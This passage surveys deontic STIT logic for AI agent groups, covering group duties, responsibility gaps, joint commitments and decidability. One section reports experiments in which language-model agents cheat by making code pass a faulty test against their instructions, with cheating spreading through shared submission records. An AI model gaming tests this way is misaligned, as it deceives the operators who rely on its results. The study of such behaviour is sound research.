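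These failures never produce contradictory duties. Tamminga and Hindriks prove that if a subgroup ought to see to it that φ, the larger group never has a duty to see to it that φ is false. Suppose that Angela ought to see to it that φ, while she and Bob together ought to see to it that φ is false. Take any undominated option of the pair. If Angela's part in it is dominated, replace that part with an undominated choice of hers that dominates it, and keep Bob's part the same. The new option is at least as good as the old one in every state, so it is also undominated. But it makes φ true, because all of Angela's undominated choices do, and this contradicts the pair's supposed duty. A designer can therefore derive the duties of a team and its members from one table of values without ever ordering them to do opposite things, as long as the team contains those members and all the choices are simultaneous.

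### Conflicts between overlapping groups

The guarantee fails for two groups that share a member without one containing the other. Tamminga and Hindriks add a third rescuer, Charlotte, who swims badly but is the only one who can operate a motorised dinghy. The swimmer now survives only if Angela and Bob both swim out, or if Bob and Charlotte go together in the dinghy. Angela and Bob can ensure a rescue regardless of what Charlotte does only if they both swim out, so they ought to do that. By the same reasoning, Bob and Charlotte ought to take the dinghy, but Bob cannot both swim out with Angela and go in the dinghy with Charlotte.

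All three together ought to see to it that the swimmer survives, and they have no duty about how Bob gets there. The conflict arises because each pair guards against inaction by the person it leaves out. Two groups with no member in common cannot conflict in this way, because the independence of agents lets both groups carry out their undominated options at once. An AI agent that serves on two overlapping teams is in Bob's position. A designer who finds such a conflict should first check whether the duty belongs to the larger team, since the conflict does not show that the values are inconsistent.

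The example comes from a model in Kooi and Tamminga's *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008). They studied conflicts involving one or two groups and one or two moral codes. In their logic, one group under one code never faces a conflict. To represent several codes, they use sentences of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that φ", which they apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

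Suppose two companies' agents, a and b, share a network, and each can hold back its traffic or flood the line. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both flood, each gets 1. If only one floods, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Agent a ought to flood in its own interest, because it gets more by flooding whatever b does. Agent a ought to hold back in b's interest. If the pair's interest is the sum of the two payoffs, a also ought to hold back in the pair's interest, since that raises the total from 4 to 6 if b holds back and from 2 to 4 if b floods.

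A specification that only requires agent a to do what it ought to do is incomplete until it specifies whose interests count. A company will write its own interests into its agent, while the network operator will want the agent to serve the sum of all parties' interests. Adding a condition on other agents' choices ("if b holds back, then in a's interest a ought to flood") leads to the equilibrium concepts of game theory.

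### What a list of individual duties leaves out

Group operators can make satisfiability undecidable, so a designer would benefit greatly if formulas about individuals could replace formulas about groups. This depends on the expressiveness of the language for individuals. One language can express a formula of another if it contains a formula that is true in exactly the same cases in every model.

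Logicians have mostly studied this question in simplified models called deontic games. All agents choose once, at the same time, and each combination of actions gives every agent the same payoff, 1 if the combination is permissible and 0 if it is forbidden. Van de Putte (2019), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, concedes that such games are arguably too simple for real coordination problems.

The example of Whiff and Poof shows that the simplification cannot represent an outcome that is acceptable but second best. If only the best outcome counts as permissible, the value of 6 becomes 0, so pushing dominates for each agent and the gap between the pair's duty and the members' duties disappears. If the outcome with value 6 also counts as permissible, the pair no longer has a duty to push.

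The full language for these games has three kinds of vocabulary besides settledness: statements that an agent or group makes an undominated choice, written ★(J), the operators for seeing to something, and the oughts. For each kind, a designer can include the group version (which covers individuals too), only the individual version, or neither, which gives 27 languages. Some of them are equivalent, because an ought is definable from the statement about undominated choices:

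⊗(J)φ is equivalent to □(★(J) → φ).

A group J ought to see to it that φ exactly when it is settled that φ is true if J makes an undominated choice. Merging equivalent languages leaves 18, no two of which can express exactly the same things. The table gives the main negative results.

| What the designer wants to express | Vocabulary that is not enough |
|---|---|
| Group J ought to see to it that φ | what groups see to, undominated individual choices, individual duties |
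| Group J sees to it that φ | what individuals see to, undominated group choices, group duties |
| Group J makes an undominated choice | what groups see to, group duties, undominated individual choices |
| Agent i makes an undominated choice | what groups see to, group duties |

A proof of such a result presents two models in which every formula of the weaker language has the same truth value, but some formula of the stronger language does not. The example of the cyclists gives a short proof for the first row. In the usual model, safe outcomes have a value of 1 and crashes 0. A second model has the same worlds, choices and facts, but swaps these values. In both models, neither of Jade's choices dominates the other, and neither of Kai's does. Every formula about what anyone sees to, or about what Jade or Kai individually ought to do, therefore has the same truth value in both. But the pair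 ought to avoid a collision in the first model and cause one in the second.

For models with different worlds or choices, the proofs use a bisimulation, which pairs the worlds of one model with those of the other. Paired worlds must agree on the basic facts, and anything the weaker language can describe from one world must have a counterpart from the world paired with it. Suppose that three sensors each vote for or against an alarm, which sounds if at least two vote for it. If all three vote for it, the first and third together see to it that the alarm sounds, since the second sensor's vote no longer matters. In another system, the third sensor is disconnected and the alarm sounds when the first two give the same vote, so the first and third together do not ensure the alarm. In both systems, no single sensor can determine whether the alarm sounds, so a language that describes only what single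 sensors see to can't distinguish the two.

For the sensors, a designer can work around the limit by naming each sensor's vote, just as keeping left stood in for the cyclists' joint result. Naming actions does not get around the proof about the cyclists' joint duty, which holds even when every action has a name. The designer could label the safe outcomes "good" and require that the good outcomes come about, but nothing in the individual vocabulary makes that label match the values. The designer would therefore be supplying the pair's duty from outside that vocabulary.

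In *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021) consider a more generous test suggested by the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which allows bridge laws connecting the vocabulary of one theory with that of another. They prove that no such law translates the statement that a group of two or more agents makes an undominated choice into the language of individual actions, omissions, abilities and obligations. *Conditional expressivity and collective deontic admissibility* develops the idea that a translation might work only under stated background conditions. Ruling out these conditional translations is harder than ruling out universal ones. For instance, the well-known results that distributed and common knowledge cannot be expressed in terms of individual knowledge concern only universal translations.

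These theorems depend on the chosen truth conditions, so a critic can reject the dominance ought and define group duty so that it reduces to individual duties. But a designer who accepts the dominance ought cannot drop the group formulas from a specification and rely on the rest to determine them.

### Dividing a group's duty by a plan

Jade has to choose a side of the road, and a duty that belongs only to the pair does little to help her choose. Tamminga and Hindriks therefore distinguish an agent's individual obligation, which the dominance ought gives it when it acts on its own, from its member obligation, which it has as part of a group with a plan.

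They define a group plan as a non-empty set of the group's undominated options that all members have adopted. A member fulfils its member obligation if it performs its part of some option in the plan. If Whiff and Poof adopt the plan that both push, each acquires a member obligation to push.

A plan that contains several options can fail even when every member follows it. "Both keep left or both keep right" is a set of undominated options for Jade and Kai. If Jade keeps left and Kai keeps right, each performs a part of one of the options, so both fulfil their member obligations, but they crash. Tamminga and Hindriks call a plan closed if every combination of the members' parts in it is also an option in the plan. If all the members follow a closed plan, the group fulfils its duty.

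"Both keep left" is closed because it has only one option. Lyon and van Berkel's method of marking allowed choices separately for each agent also produces closed sets, since the marks permit every combination of allowed choices. A designer still has to check against the values whether those combinations are good. Closedness is easy to test in a small system, and the test would catch the common mistake of giving two teams the same list of acceptable procedures and letting each pick its favourite.

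An agent's individual and member obligations can conflict. Suppose Angela and Bob, either of whom could carry out the rescue, plan for Bob to take the boat and Angela to stay ashore. Angela fulfils her member obligation by staying, but her individual obligation is still to swim. Engineers face the same choice whenever one machine stands by while another does the work. Following the plan avoids duplicated effort, while following the individual obligation protects against the other machine's failure. The logic represents both obligations but does not rank them, and Tamminga and Hindriks allow that either may outweigh the other.

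They use the distinction to argue that collective obligations are irreducible. They grant for the sake of argument that a group is just a set of individuals and a group action just a combination of individual actions, but they claim that statements about a group's duties are still not equivalent to conjunctions of statements about its members' duties.

Although member obligations are duties of individuals, Tamminga and Hindriks argue that an individualist cannot use them to reduce group obligations to individual ones, because defining a member obligation requires mentioning the group's undominated options. Group and member obligations are also not equivalent, even under a closed plan. If Angela and Bob must act together and plan to swim, but both take the boat instead, they may save the swimmer and fulfil the group's duty even though both break the plan.

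Their argument refutes the view that a complete list of individual duties includes the group's duties. It does not refute a weaker individualism, because in any one model the individuals' available choices and the values of the outcomes determine every group duty. A designer who has both can therefore calculate the group's duties without adding them as further facts.

### Who answers when a group fails

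If Jade and Kai crash without having adopted a plan or a law, the pair has failed in its duty, but neither cyclist has failed in an individual duty. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines such cases using a counterfactual definition of responsibility, under which an agent i is responsible for a bad outcome φ if φ occurred and i had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. For simultaneous choices, this can be written in STIT logic as φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ.

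A decision procedure has a responsibility gap, also called a responsibility void, if it can lead to a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible. It has diffusion of responsibility if two or more agents can be responsible for the same outcome. Jiang and Naumov regard both as undesirable, diffusion because it encourages each agent to blame another or wait for another to act.

Making the agents choose in a known order can close a gap. If Kai sees which side Jade has taken before choosing, Kai can always avoid the crash and is the only one responsible if it happens. The table adds three cases that Jiang and Naumov discuss. Its second column lists the agents responsible for the bad outcome when all choose simultaneously, and its third lists those responsible when they take turns and see all earlier choices.

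| Bad outcome | Simultaneous | In order |
|---|---|---|
| Jade and Kai take opposite sides and crash | nobody | whoever chooses second |
| Two factories pollute a river, and the fish die because both did | both | both |
| A clemency board and a governor both refuse to spare an innocent prisoner | nobody | nobody |
| Ann's costume matches neither Bob's nor Charles's, and their dance team is disqualified | nobody | Ann alone if she chooses last, otherwise two of the three |

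Clemency requires the support of both the board and the governor, so the board cannot save the prisoner alone, and the governor cannot do so once the board has refused. But either refusal guarantees the execution, so under the Chellas operator the board and the governor each see to it that the prisoner dies. The deliberative operator gives the same result because the prisoner could have lived. A designer who logs what each agent sees to would identify both as culprits, although neither is one by the counterfactual test. An approval system that needs two AI agents to agree before it releases a safety warning has the same structure.

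Earlier results suggested that gaps are very hard to avoid. Jiang and Naumov report a theorem by Naumov and Tao about procedures with several rounds of simultaneous choices, in which everyone knows everything that has happened so far. Such a procedure is free of gaps only if, on every path, some agent at some point can guarantee either outcome. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship. Braham and van Hees had found that in a certain voting setting, any procedure that avoids both gaps and fragmentation of responsibility must be a dictatorship. Duijf and Van De Putte later characterised the gap-free procedures in the same setting.

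Jiang and Naumov find many less trivial procedures without gaps or diffusion among those in which each agent acts once in a fixed order. One is the costume contest with Ann choosing last. They then ask how hard it is for a computer to check a procedure given as a logical formula instead of a full table of outcomes. A procedure has no gap if, for every bad sequence of actions, some agent had an alternative after which every continuation is acceptable. Because this condition alternates "every", "some" and "every", checking it belongs to a class of problems called Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that it is among the hardest in that class. Checking for diffusion alone needs one alternation fewer and belongs to Π₂. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither defect is only as hard as the hardest problems in Π₂.

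Both classes lie within PSPACE, so the checks are possible in principle, but no efficient method is known for large procedures. If the group has adopted a plan, blame can be assigned with less computation. When the plan is closed and the group fails, at least one member must have broken it. That member may not have been able to prevent the failure alone, so breaking the plan is grounds for blame but does not satisfy the counterfactual test. In many contracts between operators of AI agents, the parties may only need to establish a breach.

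### Which groups brought it about

The group operator also fits poorly with judgments about which agents to hold responsible. If a group sees to something, so does every larger group that contains it, so Jade and Kai still see to the crash when grouped with a spectator in another town. Belnap and others defined a stricter operator for joint agency, under which no larger group containing the one that brings something about also brings it about. Troquard (2025) objects to both extremes in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*. When a gang commits a robbery, the whole gang, part of it or several parts may be responsible, and the logic should allow each possibility.

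Troquard replaces automatic inheritance with a cohesion network. Its nodes are subgroups, and its arrows show which subgroups must help which others. Every member must appear at one end of an arrow. For three people lifting a piano, the network might have an arrow from each person to the other two.

Assistance is defined with two operators, one for bringing something about and one for trying to. Agent i successfully assists agent j in achieving φ if j tries to achieve φ, and i brings it about that if j tries, φ is true. This can hold even when neither i nor j brings about φ alone. A group brings about φ if at least one of its permitted networks has successful assistance along every arrow. For example, a spectator at a robbery who neither helps nor tries to do anything does not count as taking part in it.

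Troquard proves that the logic is decidable for every choice of permitted networks, but leaves that choice to the designer, and the verdict depends on it. Troquard also counts a group as trying to do something whenever all its members try, and admits that this may be too simple. For example, three agents that try to sell the same share, with no contact between them, would count as attempting the sale together.

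### When a set of agents becomes a group

Tamminga and Hindriks begin with the weakest sense of a group, any random collection of individuals. Many philosophers would object that strangers on a beach, or two companies' robots that have never exchanged a message, cannot yet have duties as a group. Porello's *A Logic for Reasoning about Group Norms* separates aggregated, common and corporate norms, adapting the philosopher Christian List's classification of group attitudes. In List's classification, aggregate attitudes only summarise what individuals think, common attitudes are those the members share and know they share, and corporate attitudes belong to an organised body that counts as an agent itself. A rule for "the fleet" could be any of these kinds of norm, and a company that can be sued bears duties in a very different way from a set of cars that happen to meet at a junction.

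Agents may cause harm together without being an organised group. In an example from *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008), two agents stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If exactly one of them lifts, the table tilts and the vase breaks. The breakage might be due to the one who lifted, the one who did not, both together or neither. Sergot wants a logic that can express this question even for simple machines that don't know of each other's existence, so the logic assumes nothing about joint intentions. The example supports applying group operators to arbitrary sets of agents when the question is who caused a result. It gives less support to applying the group ought to such sets, since two machines that cannot communicate have no way to adopt a plan.

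The philosopher Virginia Held, whom Tamminga and Hindriks cite, argued instead that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise itself. Her example was several bystanders in a subway car who watch someone being strangled. For AI agents, a designer could write this responsibility as an individual duty to open a communication channel and propose a plan, which each agent can fulfil alone.

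The remaining possibility is to make the existence of the group depend on commitments. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents commitments as simplices, which are points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Each point records one agent's commitments. A line joins two agents who are jointly committed, and a filled triangle joins three.

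The running example is a party. Alex invites Baldo and Carla, and Baldo accepts. If Carla declines in the group chat, she is committed to not coming. If she never replies, she has no joint commitment either way, and no simplex in the model links her to the others. If the three arrange the party in separate private chats, each pair has a commitment but the three together do not, so the model has three lines and no filled triangle. Engineers could make the same distinctions for agents that coordinate by messages, where a refusal, a lost reply and a set of pairwise agreements should lead to different expectations.

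The formula D_Gφ, "group G is jointly committed to φ", is true at a simplex X under two conditions. X must contain a point for every member of G, and φ must be true at every simplex that shares those points with X. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana illustrate the operator with a case in which Alex and Baldo are jointly committed to both coming, while neither is individually committed to both coming. (The illustration breaks a rule of their own grammar, which allows a group to be committed only to statements about its own members.)

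Under that rule, the members' points settle every statement about the members. All the simplices in the second condition share those points, so the condition requires only that φ be true at X. A joint commitment therefore holds exactly when the members are linked and what they are committed to is true. The three private chats still differ from one group agreement because the link is missing, but the formula cannot express that Baldo is committed to Alex to make sure that Carla comes.

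The dynamic version of the logic adds operators for making and changing commitments. When a group makes new commitments, an update removes the simplices that conflict with them. If Baldo has promised to "let you know", the model contains one configuration in which Baldo comes and another in which Baldo does not. Baldo's answer removes one of them.

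## Obligations that stretch over several moves

The definitions so far apply to a single choice at a single moment, but many duties take several moves to fulfil. Suppose a warehouse robot borrows a pallet today and has to return it tomorrow. No choice the robot makes today guarantees that it will return the pallet. A logic for such duties needs operators for time, and its designer has to decide whether the robot's duty today depends on what it is likely to do tomorrow.

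### What a present choice can settle

For computing it is convenient to divide time into numbered stages and to use these operators:

- Xφ ("next φ") is true when φ is true at the next stage of the same history.
- Fφ ("eventually φ") is true when φ is true at some later stage, and Gφ ("always φ") when φ is true at every later stage.
- U(φ, ψ) ("ψ until φ") is true when φ is true now or at some later stage, and ψ is true at every stage from now until just before that one.

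Belnap's condition that nobody can choose between histories before they divide connects these operators with choice. With Agt as the set of all agents, it makes this formula valid:

[Agt]Xφ → X□φ.

If all the agents together see to it that φ is true next, then φ will be settled at the next stage. Tomorrow the robot will be free to take the pallet back or keep it, so "the robot takes the pallet back" will not be settled then. Therefore no agent sees to it today that the robot takes the pallet back tomorrow, and neither do all the agents together.

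The same condition limits duties, since "ought" implies "can". The robot can have a present duty ⊗ᵢXφ only if some present choice guarantees φ at the next stage. It might have such a choice if it could commit itself now, for instance by putting the pallet on a conveyor that will carry it back. Otherwise the designer can either write X⊗ᵢφ, which means that the duty will arise tomorrow, or attach the duty to a plan that covers both days.

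### The reviewer who puts things off

Horty's 2001 book takes the second option. A strategy fixes the agent's choice at each moment it may reach within a set of moments that Horty calls a field. Horty defines the strategic ought by comparing whole strategies. If there are finitely many strategies, the agent ought to ensure φ when every undominated strategy guarantees φ.

The standard test case comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome, worth 10, is that the professor accepts and writes the review. The second best, worth 5, is that the professor declines and somebody less suitable writes it. The worst, worth 0, is that the professor accepts and never writes it. The professor is able to write the review but, after accepting, would keep putting it off.

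If the field contains only the present moment, accepting can lead to an outcome worth 10 or 0, while declining yields 5. The values are the same as in Horty's gambling case, and again neither choice dominates, so the professor has no duty either way. If the field also contains the later moment, the professor can accept and then write (worth 10), decline (5), or accept and not write (0). The first strategy dominates the other two, so the professor ought to accept.

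Philosophers call this second answer possibilism, because it bases the duty on the best course the agent could take. Jackson and Pargetter defend the rival view, actualism, which bases the duty on what the agent would do after each choice. On their view the professor ought to decline, because the professor would not write the review, so accepting leads to 0 and declining leads to 5.

Each answer has an awkward consequence. If the professor accepts the invitation, as the possibilist advises, and then behaves as everyone expects, the editor gets no review. On the actualist view, the professor's laziness removes a duty to accept that a more diligent colleague would have. Jackson and Pargetter also hold that the professor ought to accept and write, even though the professor ought not to accept. None of the ought operators described so far allows that combination, because under them a duty to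 ensure two things together always implies a duty to ensure each one.

A designer could get the actualist verdict by deleting the history on which the professor accepts and writes. But the model would then imply that the professor cannot write the review, which is false and would excuse the professor for not writing it. It is better to keep the history and add a probability p that an agent finishes what it accepts. Accepting is then worth 10p on average, which is more than the 5 for declining only if p is above one half.

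For AI agents, the two answers suit different decisions. An operator choosing an agent for a job should go by the forecast, and so should not give this job to an agent that finishes three such jobs in ten. An auditor judging that agent after it has accepted the job should compare its conduct with the best plan it had, because otherwise the agent's poor record would excuse its conduct.

### A logic with numbered stages

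The logic of Rong and Ding avoids strategies and gives each agent a separate set of allowed choices at each stage. Its models are a kind of interpreted system, a format that computer scientists already use to describe what happens in a running system. Each history is an infinite sequence of stages numbered from 0, and a formula is true or false at a pair of a history and a stage. The language has □, X and U, an operator [i] for each agent, [Agt] for all agents together, and a duty operator for each agent, here written ⊗ᵢ. The models satisfy nine conditions:

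- D0: Two histories can be alternatives to each other only at the same stage.
- D1: An agent chooses only among the histories that are still possible.
- D2: Any combination of the agents' simultaneous choices is possible.
- D3: The choice of all agents together is the intersection of their individual choices.
- D4: If two histories are undivided at the next stage, every agent makes the same choice on both now.
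- D5: The histories allowed for an agent are among those still possible.
- D6: Each agent always has at least one allowed history.
- D7: If a history is allowed for an agent, so is the rest of that agent's choice cell.
- D8: The set of histories allowed for an agent is the same whatever anybody now chooses.

The last four conditions amount to marking whole choices as allowed, as in the example of the cyclists Jade and Kai. With the clock, different choices can be marked at different stages. The table gives three uses. The first is a simple way to write a fixed deadline, and the other two follow Rong and Ding's examples.

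| What the designer wants to state | Formula |
|---|---|
| A review must be in by the third stage from now | □XX(¬d → ⊗ₐXd) |
| A borrower owes interest until the loan is repaid | U(q, ⊗ₐp) |
| A buyer can accept an offer and so bind both sides | ◇[a]X(⊗ₐp₁ ∧ ⊗ᵦp₂) |

In the first row, d means that the review has arrived. If the review has not arrived two stages from now, the reviewer ought then to see to it that it arrives at the next stage. The formula does not require the reviewer to act before then. For a promise without a date, Rong and Ding suggest F⊗ₐφ, which means that a duty will come into force at some stage, so it does not by itself bind the agent today.

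In the second row, q means that the borrower has repaid the principal, and p means that the borrower pays this year's interest. (One informal sentence in the paper swaps the two places in U, but the formal definition and the axioms use the order given here.) "Until" requires that q eventually happens, so the formula is false if the borrower never repays the principal, even if the borrower owes interest forever. A contract needs a weaker version, which is true if either U(q, ⊗ₐp) is true or the borrower owes interest now and at every later stage.

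If the borrower misses a payment, a designer may want a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force because another was violated, such as a late fee at the next stage. Marked choices allow this, but values of 0 and 1 that stay fixed for a whole history often prevent it. Van Berkel and Lyon examine two agents with two choices each, both under a duty they could break, and find only three possible patterns. In the first, breakable duties can remain for the future only if both agents disobey; in the second, only if both comply; and in the third, only if exactly one complies.

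The third row draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished duties from powers to change duties. Seller b has offered a phone to buyer a. The buyer can see to it that, at the next stage, the buyer ought to pay (p₁) and the seller ought to hand over the phone (p₂). The formula needs the operator X because, under D8, nobody can change a duty at the stage where it already applies. A company could use the same form to limit a purchasing agent by requiring that none of the agent's choices leads to a stage where the company owes more than a set amount.

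Rong and Ding acknowledge that ◇ expresses physical possibility, whereas Hohfeld's powers are legal. For example, a vandal can see to it, by breaking a window, that they ought to pay damages. This fits the formula, but lawyers would not call it a legal power. Rong and Ding's alternative is a standing rule that whenever a does φ, a certain duty follows at the next stage. The rule links the duty to a particular act, such as signing a contract, but the designer has to name the act.

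### Why a computer can decide it

Rong and Ding prove that the logic is decidable and that their axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all of these models has a proof. Both proofs use filtration, a technique that shrinks an infinite model to a finite one without changing the truth of the formulas under study.

The proof starts from a formula that the axioms do not refute and builds a model for it. The first attempt uses every complete description that the axioms do not refute as a world. Some of these descriptions are defective, such as one that contains "p will happen eventually" together with "not p now", "not p next", "not p two stages from now" and so on without end. The axioms cannot refute it, because a refutation uses only finitely many formulas, and any finite part of the description is consistent.

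Filtration removes the defect in these steps:

1. List the finitely many formulas that matter, namely the parts of the original formula, their negations and a few formulas that "until" and the duty operators require.
2. Merge two descriptions if they agree on the whole list and if the same combinations of listed formulas occur among the alternatives at their moments.
3. Build histories by following paths through the merged worlds, keeping only paths on which every "until" formula comes true as required. An induction rule for "until" ensures that such paths exist.
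4. Split the agents' choices more finely where necessary, so that the choice of all agents is exactly the intersection of their individual choices.

For a list of n formulas, there are at most about 2 to the power 2ⁿ merged worlds. A computer can therefore decide whether a formula is satisfiable by trying every structure up to that size, which takes a doubly exponential amount of memory. This is impractical, since the bound has more than 300 digits for a list of ten formulas. Rong and Ding call the bound very rough and expect the problem to be complete for 2EXPTIME. Boudou and Lorini proved 2EXPTIME-completeness for a related logic in 2018 using automata (abstract state machines), which the filtration proof does not need.

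Rong and Ding's axioms are complete for interpreted systems, which do not have to include every path through the tree of stages. Suppose a reviewer can put off the review at every stage. A full tree then includes a history in which the review never arrives. An interpreted system may leave that history out, so it can be settled that the review will arrive even though the reviewer can always delay for one more stage. Engineers sometimes rule out endless delay on purpose, for example by assuming that a scheduler eventually serves every request. A designer who wants to check whether an agent could postpone a duty forever needs full trees, whose logic the axioms do not capture.

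The logic also has no duties for groups, and its only group operator covers all agents together. It can state that Jade and Kai each have a duty to take a side, but not that they have a duty as a pair to avoid a collision. D8 also prevents Jade's duty from depending on which side Kai takes at the same moment, although the duty can depend on what Kai did a stage earlier. Rong and Ding defend this for law, which they think assigns duties to individuals, often regardless of what others do at the same time. They are more critical of the lack of an axiom linking an agent's duties at one stage to its duties at the next. Without one, a debt in a model can lapse between stages unless the designer adds a formula that keeps it in force.

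### Commitments without a duty operator

An earlier logic, from Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, does not assume that time comes in stages and has no operator for duty. A special atom, vᵢⱼ, marks worlds in which agent i fails in its commitment to agent j. Agent i is committed to j to ensure φ if two conditions hold:

- On every possible history where i sees to φ neither now nor later, vᵢⱼ is true now and forever.
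- Agent i is not already seeing to φ.

Lorini's example is a member of a conference committee who has agreed to review some articles. A theorem gives the commitment some persistence: at some later point, the reviewer either writes the reviews or is still committed. The proof assumes that nobody else can cancel the commitment, as a programme chair could by giving the articles to another reviewer. (Lorini also lists as a theorem that a commitment to ensure two things together implies a commitment to each. By the definition this fails if the agent is already seeing to one of them, since that part is discharged.)

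A commitment of this kind has no deadline. If the reviewer never writes the reviews, vᵢⱼ is true from the start, but no monitor can ever establish this, because at every stage the reviewer may still write them. Lorini left deadlines to later work. The definition is also too broad. If the sun will inevitably rise, there is no history on which i never "sees to" the sunrise in the Chellas sense, so before dawn every agent is committed to every other to make the sun rise. Using the deliberative operator in the definition would prevent this. One advantage of Lorini's approach over Rong and Ding's is that vᵢⱼ records to whom the agent owes the commitment.

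Van Berkel and Lyon extended Lorini's logic with a duty operator for each agent, and in 2019 they left open whether either version was decidable. Rong and Ding answered the question for their own language, which has numbered stages.

Jan Broersen's XSTIT handles time differently. As Lorini describes it, a single operator covers both action and the next step, so an agent's choice guarantees something about the states immediately afterwards. With separate operators for action and the next step, this is written [i]Xφ. Ciuni and Lorini (2018), in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*, observe that languages with fused operators cannot express an action whose result is simultaneous with it. This limitation matters little for a program whose commands take effect in the next state, but it matters for "Jade sees to it that Jade keeps left", which describes what Jade is doing now. XSTIT also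 allows a group's joint choice to rule out more histories than its members' choices do when combined.

### How one agent shapes another's later choice

The independence of agents covers only simultaneous choices. Over several stages, one robot can remove another's options, for instance by parking across an aisle. It can also leave every option open but change which is best, for instance by slowing traffic in one aisle so that the other robot is better off taking a different one. In *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, Lorini and Sartor add operators to represent how one agent's choices affect another's rational choices.

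A simple version of the idea uses the statement ★(b) that agent b makes an undominated choice, with values that represent b's own interests:

[a]X□(★(b) → φ).

Agent a sees to it that, at the next stage, φ is true if b chooses well according to b's own interests. Agent b can still choose badly, so a does not control b. Because ★ is equivalent to the dominance ought, the formula amounts to [a]X⊗ᵦφ. It resembles the formula for a legal power, except that a changes what b's interests favour rather than what the law requires of b.

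In *Influence and Responsibility* (2015), Lorini and Sartor use influence to define responsibility for causing another agent's violation. They compare this responsibility to an accomplice's legal liability and suggest using it to govern multi-agent systems.

### A duty not to induce cheating

The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) show what such a duty has to cover. Vaid gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

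Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The network comparison is weaker evidence that agents influence each other, because some problems may lead all agents to cheat more. The best evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed a single feature of the record. For example, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

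Let c mean that agent b cheats at the stage in question, and suppose that b will be free to cheat or not. The two most obvious ways to write agent a's duty both fail:

- ⊗ₐX¬c, "a ought to see to it that b does not cheat next", is impossible to fulfil. No present choice of a's can settle what b will freely choose.
- ⊗ₐ¬[a]Xc, "a ought to see to it that a does not see to it that b cheats next", is impossible to break. Since b will be free not to cheat, a never sees to it that b cheats, even if every agent that reads a's code copies it.

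Influence through rational choice comes closer, but it does not fit all of Vaid's results. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated, with little reason to expect approval. A definition that counts only influence on rational choices would not cover these agents, unless their goal was simply to pass the visible test. A designer could instead forbid a from raising the probability that b cheats, but that requires probabilities and an estimate of what b would have done otherwise.

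It is easier to name actions that each agent controls, as traffic law does for the cyclists, and Vaid's results help to choose them. A rule against encouraging others to cheat would achieve little, because 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater sent a message endorsing the cheat and 54 of 84 cheated without one. A rule against leaving a forbidden solution where others can read it addresses the cause. A duty to warn is also useful, but its form and timing matter. A warning in the team chat cut cheating to 18 of 84 agents in the same experiment, whereas a note placed in the record in another experiment had almost no effect. After identical warnings, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted.

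Some agents were induced to cheat without another agent's influence. Among agents that worked alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a comparison group of team agents without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The operator who writes the instructions and runs the tests therefore needs duties too. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This is the weak version of U(h, ⊗ₛ¬accept), where s is the operator's system and h means "the code has passed the hidden tests". The formula means that the system ought not to label the code as accepted until it passes.

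Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. They also depend on which model reads the record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A ban on posting forbidden solutions applies whichever models are on the team. Under a duty not to raise the probability of cheating, however, posting the same code could be a violation in one team and harmless in another, and the agent posting it may not know which models will read it.

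## What has been proved about decidability and complexity

A computer can decide whether a specification about a single moment is satisfiable, for any number of agents, if the formulas describe only what single agents see to and ought to see to. The problem becomes undecidable when there are three or more agents and the formulas may mention every group of them.

### Axioms for single agents

Ming Xu published the standard axioms for individual STIT in 1998. The language has □ and an operator [i] for each of n agents, but no operators for time.

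- The axioms of the modal logic S5 hold for □. They are □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), □φ → φ, and ◇φ → □◇φ.
- The same axioms hold for each [i].
- □φ → [i]φ. Every agent sees to whatever is settled.
- (◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ). If each agent can ensure something, then on some history all of them do.

S5 is the logic of equivalence relations, so it suits choice cells. The long axiom expresses the independence of agents. The system has two rules of proof: from φ and φ → ψ infer ψ, and from a theorem φ infer □φ. Xu proved that the system is complete.

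These axioms imply that no design can meet the draft specification in which agent a can ensure that a valve is open and agent b can ensure that it is closed. The specification requires ◇[a]open and ◇[b]¬open, so the independence axiom gives ◇([a]open ∧ [b]¬open). Whatever an agent sees to is true, so ◇(open ∧ ¬open) follows, which is impossible.

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, replace the independence axiom with one that has a more direct proof. Under the new axiom, if φ is possible, then agent k's present choice contains a world u at which every other agent's choice leaves φ possible. To find u, take a world w′ where φ is true, and combine k's present choice with the choices the other agents make at w′. By independence, some world u fits this combination.

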